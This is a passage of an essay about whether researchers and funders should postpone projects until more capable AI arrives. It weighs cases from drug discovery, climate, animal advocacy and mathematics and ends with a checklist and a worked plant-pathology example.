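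That difference could still be large. If a drug saves 50,000 lives a year, getting it three years earlier saves 150,000 people who would otherwise have died before a later AI could help them. But the early search helps nobody if the drug needs ten years of trials and AI finds a better one in the meantime. A researcher therefore has to compare when AI is likely to arrive with when patients would get the drug, which may be long after its discovery.

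MacAskill and Moorhouse think other problems can't wait. Some will arise before AI can solve them. For example, a small group might use moderately advanced AI to seize control of a country, and would then control any superintelligence that came later. Other problems are easier to solve now than later. The United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power that superintelligence brings to a 20% chance of all of it, but once one has won, it has no reason to share. Countries are also setting rules for autonomous weapons now, and those rules may last. Historians have a more ordinary reason not to wait when the people they want to interview are old and may die.

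Treaties, institutions and education take a long time, and superintelligence might not speed them up much. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if people stay in charge, their decisions will depend partly on what they have already learned. They also recommend work that would let AI help sooner, including gathering good data in a field and defining clear questions for AI to answer.

This advice gives some support to both of the crop-disease fund's programmes. Collecting data would let AI help with crop diseases sooner, and plant pathologists take years to train. But the reason to train people in advance is that somebody must be able to judge what AI recommends, which supports training a few excellent pathologists more than training many to do routine diagnosis.

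### Accepting harm now

Some people, like Eric Schmidt, go beyond postponing research and would accept more emissions from data centres now because they expect advanced AI to repair the damage. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft chapter for a book on AI ethics, argues against this gamble. Problems such as climate change are hard partly because many people, companies and countries would have to act against their short-term interests. A superintelligence would have to find a solution that works, that everyone finds morally acceptable and that people can carry out in time, and there may not be one.

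The chapter also argues that superintelligence will almost certainly come too late to help, which is much harder to believe after the progress of 2026. Its point about cooperation is stronger, because a machine could draft an excellent climate treaty and governments could still refuse to sign it. The machine might get around this by inventing energy so cheap that nobody has to sacrifice anything, but being very intelligent does not guarantee that it could invent that.

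Postponing a project is also easier to reverse than causing damage, such as warming the planet with carbon dioxide. A scientist who waits for AI and is disappointed can still start the project late.

### Cancer, fusion and farm animals

People in progress studies, a movement that studies how science and technology improve human life, have argued about whether AGI makes their work pointless. In one online exchange, a participant found the case for powerful AI compelling but objected to some people's conclusion that there is no point in working on cancer, ageing or fusion power because AGI will soon either kill everyone or solve every problem. The participant thought that too much was unknown to plan this way, and that machines may think only in the sense that submarines swim.

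Another participant replied that AGI would almost certainly be built eventually unless a catastrophe prevented it, but did not claim that it would come soon. They suggested dividing money and people among several futures and planning for each separately. They also mentioned futures in which a dictatorship or a small elite controls AGI.

The prospect of AGI does not make other research pointless, even if AGI is only five years away. Cancer research could help people who get cancer before then, and it would still matter afterward if AGI could cure cancer but its owners used it for something else. However, someone who thinks AGI is likely by 2036 should expect less from a fusion project that cannot supply any electricity before 2045.

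Animal advocates disagree about how much of the present world would survive AGI. One used to work towards ending factory farming by 2100, but now suggests aiming for advanced AI, and the people who control it, to take animals' interests into account by 2030. The advocate would continue some work that helps if AGI comes late, and points out that much of the work for 2030, such as building relationships with AI companies, would be useful in either case.

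A second advocate complains that colleagues treat AGI as little more than a faster laboratory. They expect it to make cheap meat from animal cells, but still prepare for farm lobbies to get that meat banned, as if politics would otherwise stay the same. The advocate sees only two plausible futures. Either AI progress slows down and ordinary campaigning makes sense, or superintelligence changes society so much that present campaign plans become useless. A reader doubted that this would much change how money should be spent, and the advocate agreed that ordinary campaigns are worthwhile in case AGI arrives late.

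More than two futures are possible. AGI might exist for years while parliaments keep passing and repealing laws at their usual speed. But the complaint about inconsistency is fair. Different programmes can start from different premises, as Bratman's account of acceptance allows, but no single programme should assume that AI will be very good at biology and have no effect on anything else.

### Researchers who have changed their plans

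Mathematicians have had to face these questions sooner than most researchers. In *The Future of Mathematics*, Avigad (2026) recalls that he was still telling audiences in January that AI had not substantially affected the subject. By November he was saying that AI had suddenly become very good at proving theorems, and that students and young researchers especially did not know what to do. He still expects mathematics to thrive.

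In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write that AI can now produce a decent result within an hour, with little or no human help. They advise mathematicians to stop competing with machines to prove theorems. Mathematicians could instead explore with AI's help, explain the results, and repair the existing literature and put it into a form computers can check. They also want universities to judge people less by their papers and more by talks, oral examinations and work with others.

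In *Claude-shaped science*, the physicist Matthew Schwartz (2026) describes how he changed his choice of problems. He stopped fighting Anthropic's model Claude and let it look for problems that suited it. This led him to build a toolkit for exact calculations, which Claude connected to ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. Many connections were correct but unremarkable, so Schwartz brought in specialists who knew which questions mattered in their fields.

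AI also influences researchers' choice of topics in less visible ways. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Scientists exploring new directions often asked it to propose what to investigate. Once they had a specific question, they usually asked it only to refine or evaluate their idea. Codreanu and colleagues report a tilt towards safer questions, which is a reason not to leave the choice of topic to AI.

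These researchers have mostly responded to AI that already exists, so their choices are weak evidence about how to plan for AGI. There is even less evidence about funders. Hall mentions a September 2026 memo in which the US National Science Foundation made AI a research priority, but that was a decision to support the use of AI, not to postpone other work.

A whole field can't safely postpone its work the way one researcher can. In *Navigating the AI crisis*, Aougab (2026) argues against funding mathematics according to who, or what, produces the most truths. Aougab regards mathematics as a human practice that would die if people stopped doing it. Even someone who cares only about results has a reason to keep people in the field, since Schwartz needed specialists to tell him which results mattered. If a generation of students stays away and AI then disappoints, the field will have lost many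 of the people who could have taught the next generation.

### Tests for a single project

A researcher who is deciding whether to start a project can write down answers to these questions:

1. How long will each part take, and which parts could AI shorten?
2. Who would use the result before AI could have produced it, and how much would they gain each year?
3. Will the evidence still exist if the work starts later?
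4. If AI takes over halfway, how much of the finished work could it use?
5. Will the work teach the researcher something they need in order to judge what AI produces?
6. What is the best other use of the same years?

The answers can differ a good deal within one field, as they would for a plant pathologist choosing among four projects:

| Project | Effect of waiting for AI | Decision |
|---|---|---|
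| Sampling a wheat disease during this year's outbreak | The evidence disappears | Start now |
| Testing a resistant variety over eight growing seasons | The trial takes almost as long and ends later | Start now, and let AI analyse the results |
| Searching for a new fungicide by hand | AI may do most of the search, but farmers may get the fungicide later | Start only if farmers could use it well before AI is likely to find one |
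| Reanalysing old harvest records | AI may finish in weeks | Try it with today's AI first |

The researcher should also check that the decision does not depend on a single forecast. In 2024 Ethan Mollick, who teaches at a business school, recommended in his newsletter One Useful Thing that organisations plan for four futures: AI stops improving, improves steadily, improves exponentially or becomes AGI. Sampling the outbreak makes sense in all four. Searching for the fungicide by hand makes most sense in the first two, so before spending six years on it, the pathologist needs some confidence that one of those two will happen.

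Once a year, the researcher can also ask the newest AI system to redo a part of the project that is finished but not yet published, and compare the results. If the system does six months' work in a week and its answer proves correct when checked, the researcher should give it the rest of that kind of work and spend the time on the parts that AI still can't do.
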